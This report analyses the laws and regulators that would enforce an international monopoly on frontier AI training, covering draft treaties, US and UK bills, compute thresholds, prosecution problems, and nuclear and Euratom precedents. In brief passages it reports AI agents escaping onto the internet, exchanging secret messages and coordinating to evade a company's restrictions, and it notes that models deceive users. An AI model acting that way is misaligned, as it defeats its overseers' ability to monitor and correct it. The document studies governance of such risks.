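# National laws and regulators enforcing an international monopoly on frontier AI development

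## The duties an exclusive international developer places on its members

Under a proposed international monopoly on frontier AI, states would agree by treaty that only a single jointly run body may build the most advanced AI systems. That body is the exclusive developer, and the states that join and enforce the rule at home are its member states. No such body exists. If one did, national governments would do most of the enforcement, because companies, data centres and programmers are all in some state's territory and the developer would have no police force.

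Those governments would mainly have to police training. Developers train a modern AI model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through computers, which adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run or modify the model. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations.

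Developers train AI models on specialised chips. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats usual for training, and analysts commonly measure stocks of other chips in H100-equivalents. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which run data centres and sell time on the computers in them. Deployment is a separate step after training, in which the developer makes the model available for use, for example through a website or by publishing its weights.

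### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility, with membership open to all states. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a fixed amount of computing, under a moratorium that applies to everyone else. A footnote suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) roughly equates with ChatGPT. The leading models at the time had already passed it. A treaty of this kind would reserve frontier training, meaning any training above the limit, for the exclusive developer.

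Member states would order cloud providers to block larger training runs on their territory, verify one another's compliance, keep a directory of AI chips, and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside or cheat. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the cloud rule to need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of training runs. That looks optimistic, because a provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper bound on the FLOP used, but does not necessarily know whether the customer used them for training or for answering users' questions. A firm that owns its chips has no provider to monitor it, and the same paper describes the chips as untracked and freely sold to most buyers.

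Miotti adds a lower "danger threshold" to the "moratorium threshold", above which only MAGIC may train models. Between the two, companies may train models if they persuade a regulator, usually a national one that MAGIC has certified, that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. Nothing changes below the danger threshold. A national regulator would thus have two rather different jobs, refusing every company above the moratorium threshold and weighing safety evidence between the two thresholds.

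In both their abstract and their conclusion, Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside political feasibility and the legislation that would enforce a ban on large training runs. They sketch only an order of events, with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries coming before the treaty. Miotti proposed a similar sequence with dates, in which most major AI powers would have signed within 12 months of the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but none has. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, cites MAGIC alongside other schemes for governing AI internationally, such as the framework convention on global AI challenges that Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024.

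### From treaty to domestic law

A treaty binds states, so if a company trains a forbidden model, the state that let it happen is in breach, not the company. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft companion text to MAGIC, places nearly every duty on "Each State Party", which undertakes to prohibit, regulate, report and investigate. The few clauses that mention developers describe what states must require of them.

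A treaty promise can bind a firm in two ways. The first is direct effect. In some countries, including the Netherlands and France, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law, and a court can apply a provision directly if its wording is precise enough to need no further legislation. The second is an implementing law, a national statute that turns the treaty duty into rules for people and companies. The United Kingdom uses only the second, because a treaty doesn't change British law until Parliament legislates. Most countries fall between these two systems.

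Direct effect is almost useless for enforcing a ban on training. A state that "undertakes to prohibit" training is promising to make a law, and a judge cannot convict anyone under that law until it exists. Miotti's draft names no penalty and no domestic office to investigate. Direct effect has also mostly helped people claim rights against a government, whereas a training ban needs duties that the government can enforce against people. Even a country where treaties automatically become domestic law would therefore have to pass an implementing law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires of its members. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers limits on training, likewise assumes that states carry out the measures at home, while international verification gives each of them confidence that its rivals are complying.

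A state can also pass its statute before the treaty is agreed. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, puts national legislation in its first phase and international institutions in its second, and the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page presents a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". A state that legislates early has to guess the treaty's limit, definitions and exceptions, and will probably have to amend its law when the guesses turn out wrong.

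### Five domestic tasks

A member state would have to ban frontier training, authorise the exclusive developer as the only exception, locate chips, monitor cloud providers, punish violations, and decide who has authority over the models the developer releases. For example, a firm there might plan a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MAGIC limit, on 4,000 rented H100s. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their nominal speed, the run would take about 36 days and cross the limit on the eighth day.

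The firm does not exceed the limit until that eighth day. A law that bans only exceeding the limit gives officials no grounds to act while the firm signs its contracts, so the prohibition has to cover planning and attempts. Under Miotti's draft, states should be able to stop a run before it crosses the threshold or immediately after. The draft's definition of FLOP could also cause trouble because it counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or shorter formats, so the firm's lawyers could argue that little of the run counts toward the limit.

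The limit on computing also has to change over time. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing alone would not pause AI development, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same computing. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, and Miotti's draft would have an international agency adjust it. Each national legislature would then have to either act every time the limit changes or adopt in advance whatever limit the agency sets, in which case the agency's decisions would change what counts as a crime in that country.

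Under ordinary licensing, a firm could get permission to train a frontier model. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, for instance, describes a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, which a developer can seek by presenting detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures. Under a monopoly, the regulator would have to refuse the firm however good its plans were, because only the exclusive developer can hold the licence. In most member states, the exception for that developer would cover little domestic activity, since its facility would be elsewhere (Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site). These states would still need to protect citizens who work at the facility, and companies that sell it chips, from prosecution under their own bans.

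The firm might not apply, in which case the national authority, the domestic office that implements the treaty and deals with the international body, has to learn of the run from whoever controls the chips. Miotti's draft requires states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, under a procedure that must also allow inspectors to detect secret sites. ControlAI's regulator would license cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second and make them track hardware and check who their customers are. That rate is about a hundred H100s at nominal speed. A site of that size would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the firm's provider is well above the threshold. If the firm splits the work among several providers, each sees only part of it, but an authority that pools their records might see the whole run.

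If the authority discovers a prohibited training run on day five, with a month left, a prosecution that takes months or years will be too slow to stop it. The authority therefore needs the power to order the firm or the provider to stop the run. Miotti calls the machinery for this a "kill switch" and wants governments to practise using it, for example by arranging with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Fines and prison sentences come later and mainly deter other firms. Penalties must also cover the model's weights, because a company that pays a fine but keeps the weights still has the model it wanted.

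If the firm gives up training and asks instead to build a product on a model that the exclusive developer has released, it is unclear who may approve the request. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to share its benefits with all members, beginning with scientific results, once someone has verified that they are safe, but they do not settle whether a national regulator could refuse a release or attach conditions to it. Miotti's draft requires states to prohibit the deployment, possession and use of systems above the limit, as well as their development, and makes no exception for the international agency that states are to negotiate. A parliament that copied the article word for word would therefore outlaw the exclusive developer's own products, along with several commercial models that were on sale in 2023.

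Releasing a model can also change which chips states must monitor. The regime in *The Closing Window* would let people keep running existing models. But if a catastrophically dangerous model came into existence, states would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, in far more places than the sites with thousands of chips they had been looking for. *The Closing Window* warns that containment at that point may be prohibitively difficult.

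### A monopoly and a total ban

A total ban needs most of the same legal and enforcement powers as a monopoly. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the United Kingdom, would make it a crime to develop AI capable of neutralising or circumventing the armed forces, the government or the police. It provides for a register of computing providers, inspections and sentences of up to life. It binds the Crown and exempts no developer. A law implementing a monopoly must exempt one body, so an inspector who finds otherwise forbidden work would also have to establish whose it is.

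The exception for the exclusive developer causes much of the legal difficulty. A rival firm can ask a court why the developer may do work that the firm may not, when both have the same chips and methods, and the state will need a reason that satisfies its own rules on equal treatment. A state that banned everyone would largely avoid this challenge. Foreign suppliers may also have a trade complaint, since the state has closed a market to them and steered demand towards a single source. Supervision seems harder still, because the exclusive developer would answer to whatever governing body the treaty sets up. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, officials from most member states would have no right to enter the developer's premises.

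Whether the exception is worth this trouble depends on what one expects from the laboratory. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to manage misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend), but centralisation could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. A total ban avoids creating such a centre of power and a stock of secrets to guard, but it also creates no laboratory to work on making advanced AI safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that MAGIC's techniques, if they got out, could make the largest existing models significantly more capable, which would make every member's prohibition harder to enforce.

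A ban can later become something close to a monopoly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. A member that had enacted a plain prohibition would then have to amend its law to exempt the project. A multinational developer need not be exclusive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a research partnership among several states, the "AI bridge powers", to protect their sovereignty and competitiveness. States can found such a laboratory without forbidding anyone else to train, in which case none of the five tasks arises.

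### The available evidence

No state has enacted the national laws such a monopoly would need, and recent political effort has gone into bans. In January 2026 a UK minister dismissed a call in the House of Lords for an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hersey 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). The MP Alex Sobel has since introduced ControlAI's bill in the Commons as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In the United States, lawmakers unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On the same day Miotti, one of the three people who had proposed MAGIC, called for prohibition in *Governments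 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

Evidence about such a monopoly therefore has to be indirect. Draft agreements and bills show what advocates want governments to enact, but not whether it would work. Governments have reserved nuclear material and narcotics to single bodies, and the record of arms-control treaties gives some idea of how many states pass the laws they promise. Constitutional and trade rulings help in judging whether a state could lawfully favour one developer, though mostly by analogy with other monopolies. AI laws already in force show what regulators can demand of developers today, and estimates of chip stocks and training costs help in judging whether an authority could have found the imagined firm by day five, or at all.

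## What draft agreements and bills ask governments to enact

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more detailed than Miotti's draft treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. MIRI is an American non-profit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control. Its treaty would halt development rather than create a monopoly, but both would require much the same domestic ban, so the draft is a good guide to the laws that member states would have to pass.

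### The MIRI draft

Article I commits each member not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), to prohibit and prevent others from doing so within its jurisdiction, and not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Article II defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. A parliament could not do much with these two articles alone, because nobody can predict with confidence which training run would produce such a system. Scher and colleagues concede this, so although they would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, Article IV limits computing instead.

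Members must ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the figure that MAGIC also suggests. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones have no requirements. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which ordinarily means further training of a finished model. The draft also counts any training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their weights are public. Nobody can recall public weights, so the lower ceiling is meant to limit how much people can improve those models.

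The imagined firm with 4,000 rented H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in under two hours and 10^23 in about 18 hours, so almost any serious training on those chips would need permission. Its lawyers' argument about number formats would also fail, because the draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw total, whichever is higher.

The firm's government would report the planned training run to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's international office, and submit all the training code and data with an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site, rather than the firm's government, would then decide whether to permit the run. Both would have to approve in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. They would check, among other things, that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Brazil's authority, for example, would mostly forward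 documents for firms in Brazil and stop runs that lacked approval.

Even that modest role needs legislation. Brazil would have to compel a company to show its trade secrets to foreign officials, and make those officials' refusal binding under Brazilian law. The company would probably want to appeal, but the draft's dispute procedure is open only to states. A national law would therefore have to either create a remedy in the domestic courts or explicitly rule one out.

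The limits can also change faster than a parliament can amend the law. Where delay would be a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it. Suppose a firm is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 5 × 10^23. National law would have to settle whether the firm commits a crime by continuing, and whether it may resume the run if the change lapses. A legislature could avoid some of this uncertainty by making it a crime to disobey an order to stop, so that nobody breaks the law without notice.

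Only Article IX requires members to create or empower a domestic agency that can punish people, and it covers research, not training. The agency would stay in contact with researchers working near banned topics, penalise those who do banned research, and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Members must amend their laws to make the penalties proportionate and strong enough to deter. No clause sets a penalty for training above the limit, so legislators who copied the draft would have to write the central offence themselves. Article IV obliges a state to ban such runs, and to report and halt any it discovers, but a state could arguably comply with a ban backed by a small fine. Perhaps Scher and colleagues meant to leave penalties for training to the annexes, where they put much of the detail, or expected their chip rules to make large illegal runs impractical.

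### Rewriting the halt as a monopoly

Article IV.4 of the draft lets the international technical body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. Under supervision, some of these projects could exceed 10^24 FLOP, which the draft forbids for everyone else.

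A monopoly would need the existing clause to exempt a named body rather than kinds of work. A revised version might let the technical body authorise the joint developer, and no other entity, to train above 10^24 FLOP. Without the words "no other entity", the Director-General could authorise more developers. Article I would also have to change, because a frontier laboratory would be doing essentially what members promise not to permit. So would the list of approved techniques, because a laboratory limited to known methods cannot do much research. It is also unclear who should judge the developer's safety, because the Director-General would be ruling on a sister organisation if the same coalition ran both the laboratory and the technical body.

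Most members would have no vote on these changes. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could turn the halt into a monopoly without other members' consent. Whether those members then had to amend their own laws would depend on the wording. A statute that forbids training above the limit outright would need an amendment, which a parliament might refuse. A statute that forbids such training "without authorisation under the treaty" would allow the exclusive developer to train as soon as the treaty authorised it. The second wording would be convenient for ministers but alarming for a parliament that thought it was voting for a halt.

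### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent national bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders has published its text. The bill had no number on the day of its release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by the end of the session on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it in the next Congress.

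The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The wording seems to have changed during September. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

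On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If he was right, the summary's definition could have outlawed Astra the day it came out, because it included the word "match". A requirement to beat people in most domains is harder to meet, though AI models may soon meet it.

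Accounts of the bill also differ over what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to their users, so a ban on systems that can deceive people might cover most chatbots now on sale. Treating deception as a warning sign would only lead to closer inspection.

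The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Tying the end to staffing looks like a weakness, because an administration could end the pause quickly by filling the posts and writing lenient rules, or prolong it for years by leaving a few posts empty. After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

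The imagined firm's training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is half the size that would trigger the pause in the American bill, but the MIRI draft would forbid it. At the same speed, the firm would have to keep training for about 73 days before the pause applied. If the United States passed the bill and then joined a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, Congress would have to lower the bill's threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24.

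People who violate the bans, or attempt to, would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Dissolving a company does not destroy its model. Liquidators normally sell a dissolved company's assets to pay its creditors, and the model's weights might be the most valuable asset. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but the summary does not mention models built in violation of only the pause.

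The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. The new department and the State Department would together pursue agreements for a worldwide ban, not a joint laboratory. The permanent prohibition at home covers every "person or entity" (whether that includes federal agencies is a separate question). An exclusive developer trying to build superintelligence could therefore not legally operate in the United States unless Congress amended the law.

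Some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk is "not how this works in any other industry". This is a reasonable argument for compulsory rules, but it does not address foreign competition. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

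Sen. Bernie Sanders's better reply is that the companies are losing control of what they build. A press release from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites a July episode in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. There's little to gain from reaching the technology first if the main danger is that nobody can control it, but the critics' objection stands if the main danger is a rival government that can. President Trump takes the second view, and told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

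The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Earlier in September he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal, so he and the sponsors may disagree partly about whether the treaty or the statute should come first.

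### Other bills

Other American bills are milder. Under a bill sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, a government programme would assess advanced systems, including any that might be turning into superintelligence. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and has not reached a floor debate, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Its threshold for advanced AI is 10^26 operations, according to a summary on Congress Docket, which is ten times the Sanders and Casar figure and a hundred times MIRI's. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. This keeps elected legislators in control of the threshold, but makes changing it much slower than leaving it to MIRI's Director-General. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on the day Sanders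 announced the superintelligence ban, would only have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, as Common Dreams reported.

ControlAI's British bill relies on a criminal ban. The group, which also produced *A Narrow Path*, has a separate licensing scheme that uses the same 10^25 threshold as Sanders and Casar.

| Text | Conduct forbidden | Regulator | Penalty | Exceptions |
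|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty (2023) | Developing, deploying, possessing or using systems above the computing limit | An international agency; no domestic office named | None named | None, even for the agency |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23; unapproved training above 10^22; work that materially advances toward superintelligence | Coalition Technical Body with US and Chinese inspectors; a domestic agency for research | Left to national law; must deter forbidden research | Projects that the technical body authorises, some above 10^24 |
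| Bill by Sanders and Casar | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing AI at 10^25 operations or more during the pause | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | After the pause, chartered companies with approved systems; none for superintelligence |
| ControlAI's UK bill | Developing AI able to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, government or police | Register of computing providers, with inspections | Up to life in prison | No developer exempt |

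### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A legislature can define the crime by its outcome, such as building superintelligence or an AI that can defeat the army, or by a measurable act, such as training an AI with more than 10^24 FLOP. ControlAI's bill defines it by outcome, Miotti's treaty by a measurable act, and MIRI's draft and the American bill by both.

Suppose the imagined firm finishes its model and is charged with developing superintelligence. The prosecutor would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the model meets the legal definition. If the law defines superintelligence as the ability to destroy humanity, no one can safely demonstrate that the model has it. Expert witnesses would argue from test scores and simulations, and the defence would hire its own experts. An ability to beat people in most domains is easier to test, but the law would have to say which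 domains count and whether "people" means the average adult or the best specialists.

The prosecutor would probably also have to prove what the firm knew or intended. The firm could say it did not know what the training would produce, and quote MIRI's own researchers in support. If the offence required no knowledge or intention, engineers could go to prison for an accident.

Timing is a worse problem, because the crime is complete only once the dangerous system exists. To act earlier, the state would have to charge an attempt, which under American federal law generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Many AI laboratories have said that they aim to surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Such statements would be excellent evidence of intent, but the companies would probably stop making them on legal advice.

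Training above a computing limit is much easier to prove. The prosecutor would need the rental contract, the provider's logs and a calculation of the number of chips times their speed and running time. Engineers budget computing in advance, so the firm could hardly deny knowing the total. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and a firm might still argue that the definition excludes the computing it uses to have an older model write training data for a new one. It might also split one run into two and deny that they are connected.

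A legislature can restrict an activity that is even easier to observe. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Such large building sites are hard to hide, but the ban would also block data centres that would never train a frontier model.

Legal limits on something measurable, such as the computing used in training, match the danger less well over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take less than 10^24 in a little over two years, and anyone could then seek approval to train it under a limit meant to forbid it. A huge but harmless run would still be a crime. A ban on superintelligence itself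 would not go out of date in this way, and it would still cover a firm that found a method needing few chips.

MIRI's draft tries to link the two. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This makes sense between states, because Article XII allows members to respond to superintelligence projects with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force, and the assumption means they don't have to argue about a rival's motives first. In a criminal trial, it would conflict with the presumption of innocence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. A national legislature would do better to leave the assumption out and make training above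 the limit a serious crime in its own right.

Definitions based on outcomes are more useful to a licensing office than to a court. An office can refuse an application because the company has not shown that its planned model falls short of superintelligence, whereas in a trial any doubt counts in the company's favour. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill might therefore matter most as a limit on what the new department could approve.

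An exception for a monopoly is also easier to write into the computing limit than into the ban on superintelligence. A statute can allow one named body to train above 10^24 FLOP at listed sites, and an inspector can check whether it stays within those terms. Parliament could keep the ban on superintelligence for everyone, including the exclusive developer. The developer's staff would then risk prosecution if their research produced superintelligence, and they would presumably want to know in advance who decides whether a system meets that definition.

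## Past laws that reserved nuclear material and narcotics to one body

In 1946, the US Congress reserved the production of nuclear bomb material for a single public body, and private companies stayed out. European governments later gave a joint agency the sole right to sign uranium contracts, and a drug treaty required opium-growing countries to set up national monopolies, but some trade bypassed both arrangements.

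### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

A nuclear bomb needs fissionable material, mainly plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and making either takes a large plant. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later, and of every plant that could make it in quantity. Nobody else could produce the material, and anyone who possessed it needed the Commission's permission. Congress also forbade Americans to take part in production abroad, even indirectly.

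Private companies still did much of the work. The Commission could hire contractors to run its plants if the contract allowed frequent inspections and barred unauthorised subcontracting. General Electric, for example, ran the Hanford plutonium works as a contractor. An exclusive AI developer could use companies in the same way, as long as it kept ownership of the computers and the results.

Small research plants were exempt if the Commission thought they could not make enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The test depended on a plant's capacity, regardless of its owner's intentions. A similar AI law might ban private ownership of any cluster able to reach 10^24 FLOP within, say, three months. The imagined firm's 4,000 H100s could reach that total in eight days, so the firm would be in breach before it trained anything. A laboratory with 100 such chips would need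 more than nine months and could keep them. The drawback is that the law would also apply to large clusters used only to answer users' questions.

Anyone who wilfully broke the main prohibitions, or attempted or conspired to, faced up to five years in prison. Offenders who meant to help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years, and those who meant to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. Leaking secret nuclear data carried similar penalties. The Commission could also ask a court for an order against anyone it judged "about to" break the law, though a court would have to act quickly to stop an AI training run already under way.

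The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the Atomic Energy Commission add substances to the list of fissionable materials. Ownership of a substance passed to the Commission, with compensation, as soon as it was listed. A technical finding by officials could therefore turn lawful possession into a crime. A treaty body could do the same by lowering a limit on computing. The Act also revoked patents, again with compensation, on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. Inventors generally had sixty days to report new discoveries in either field. The AI equivalent would be a duty to report any training method that gets more out of the same chips.

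Section 8 of the Act provided that any part of it that conflicted with a later international agreement would lose its force if the Senate or Congress had approved the agreement. Weeks before the Act became law, the American delegate Bernard Baruch had proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union objected to giving up its veto over punishments and to the United States keeping its bombs until the system was running. The Baruch Plan is probably the closest precedent for an exclusive international developer, but governments never created the authority, so there is no record of national enforcement.

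Within the United States, the monopoly seems to have kept private competitors out, and there is no sign that any company tried to enrich uranium in secret. But this was an unusually easy case, because Congress in 1946 only had to stop an industry from starting. The government had built the plants itself during the war (the K-25 enrichment plant alone cost about half a billion dollars), and it was practically the only customer for what they made. AI companies already own their clusters and models and have paying users, so a government setting up an AI monopoly now would have to close or buy out an existing industry.

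### From monopoly to licences

The full monopoly lasted eight years. The 1946 Act did not let the Commission license commercial activities that produced fissionable material. A uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so an electricity company could not own a power reactor. By the early 1950s several companies wanted to, and the argument for refusing them had weakened. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the monopoly no longer kept the weapon in American hands. Both countries were also working on nuclear power. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower promised to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

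The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress kept government ownership of all special nuclear material, a new term for much the same substances that earlier law covered, so companies had to lease their fuel. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) ended mandatory government ownership. President Lyndon Johnson, in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), called this the most significant amendment to atomic energy law since 1954. After a transition period that ended in 1973, power companies had to own their fuel. They still needed licences, because the 1964 law left the Commission's regulatory powers intact.

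Uranium enrichment stayed in government hands until it was privatised in 1998. The U.S. Congress had opened reactors to private ownership first, then fuel, and enrichment only decades later, roughly in order from the least direct route to a bomb to the most direct. Private ownership may also have changed what the criminal law had to cover. Once companies could lawfully hold the material, the danger was that someone would divert it, and around 1969 Congress considered a bill to raise the penalties for doing so.

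An AI monopoly might loosen in similar stages, with companies first allowed to adapt the exclusive developer's models and only much later to train competing ones. Reversing a stage would be harder than it was with uranium. The 1946 Act required the Commission to recall material from users who ignored safety standards, and users no longer had the material once they returned it. A government could order companies to return or delete the developer's weights but could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

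### Euratom's exclusive right to sign

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, resembles an AI treaty more closely than the American Act does, because several states gave the exclusive right to a joint body. Six countries founded it in 1957. Under Article 52 of their treaty, only its Supply Agency may sign contracts to supply uranium ores, source materials (natural uranium and thorium) and special fissile materials (plutonium and enriched uranium), whether they come from inside or outside the Community. The Agency also has an option to buy any of these materials produced in the member states. The Community owns the special fissile materials, except military stocks, but this makes little practical difference to a power company, because anyone who lawfully holds the materials may use and consume them without limit.

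The drafters expected uranium to be scarce, so they planned for the Agency to collect orders, compare them with the available supply, and share out what there was. Instead there was a surplus, and the United States began to export enriched uranium for civilian use. From 1960 users could negotiate contracts for natural uranium directly with suppliers, and a contract counted as the Agency's own unless the Agency objected within eight days.

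France then stopped applying the rules altogether. Article 76 required the Council of Ministers to confirm the supply rules or adopt new ones seven years after the treaty took effect. By the end of 1964 it had done neither. In November 1965 the French government told companies that the rules no longer applied, and the French Atomic Energy Commission traded without the Agency. It bought 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from a centre at Kahl in Germany, 116 kilograms of plutonium from the Italian electricity company ENEL, and more plutonium from Canada. It also supplied an Italian research body with about two tonnes of enriched uranium.

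The European Commission sued France, which argued that the rules had lapsed, that they were suited to a shortage that never came, and that the Agency only formally approved purchases from a near-monopoly supplier, the United States. The Court of Justice rejected these arguments in *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971). It held that member states had transferred real powers to permanent institutions and could take them back only under an express provision of the treaty. The supply rules remained binding even if market conditions made them less necessary for a time. France could not plead legal uncertainty either, since it could have taken the Council to court for failing to decide. The Court dismissed only a smaller complaint about missing annual reports.

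That principle would help an international AI body if a member tried to leave the treaty gradually, but enforcement as slow as in the French case would be a problem. The European Commission discovered the contracts mainly through inquiries in 1968, although the French government had never hidden its position, and judgment came six years after the instruction to companies. France had to pay the costs of the case but no fine. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year, which would reduce it by a factor of about 700 over six years. A treaty with a review date should also state which rules apply if the review produces no decision, because France based its argument on the lack of such a provision.

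The Euratom Supply Agency still has its exclusive right, but uses it mainly to check deals that others have made. Its *Contract management* page sets out the procedure for a uranium purchase, in which the buyer and seller sign first and then send the contract to the Agency within 10 working days. The Agency then has 10 working days to sign or refuse, unless it needs more information, and it must give reasons for a refusal or for any conditions. The parties can appeal to the European Commission, which has sided with the Agency in the few appeals so far, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* page.

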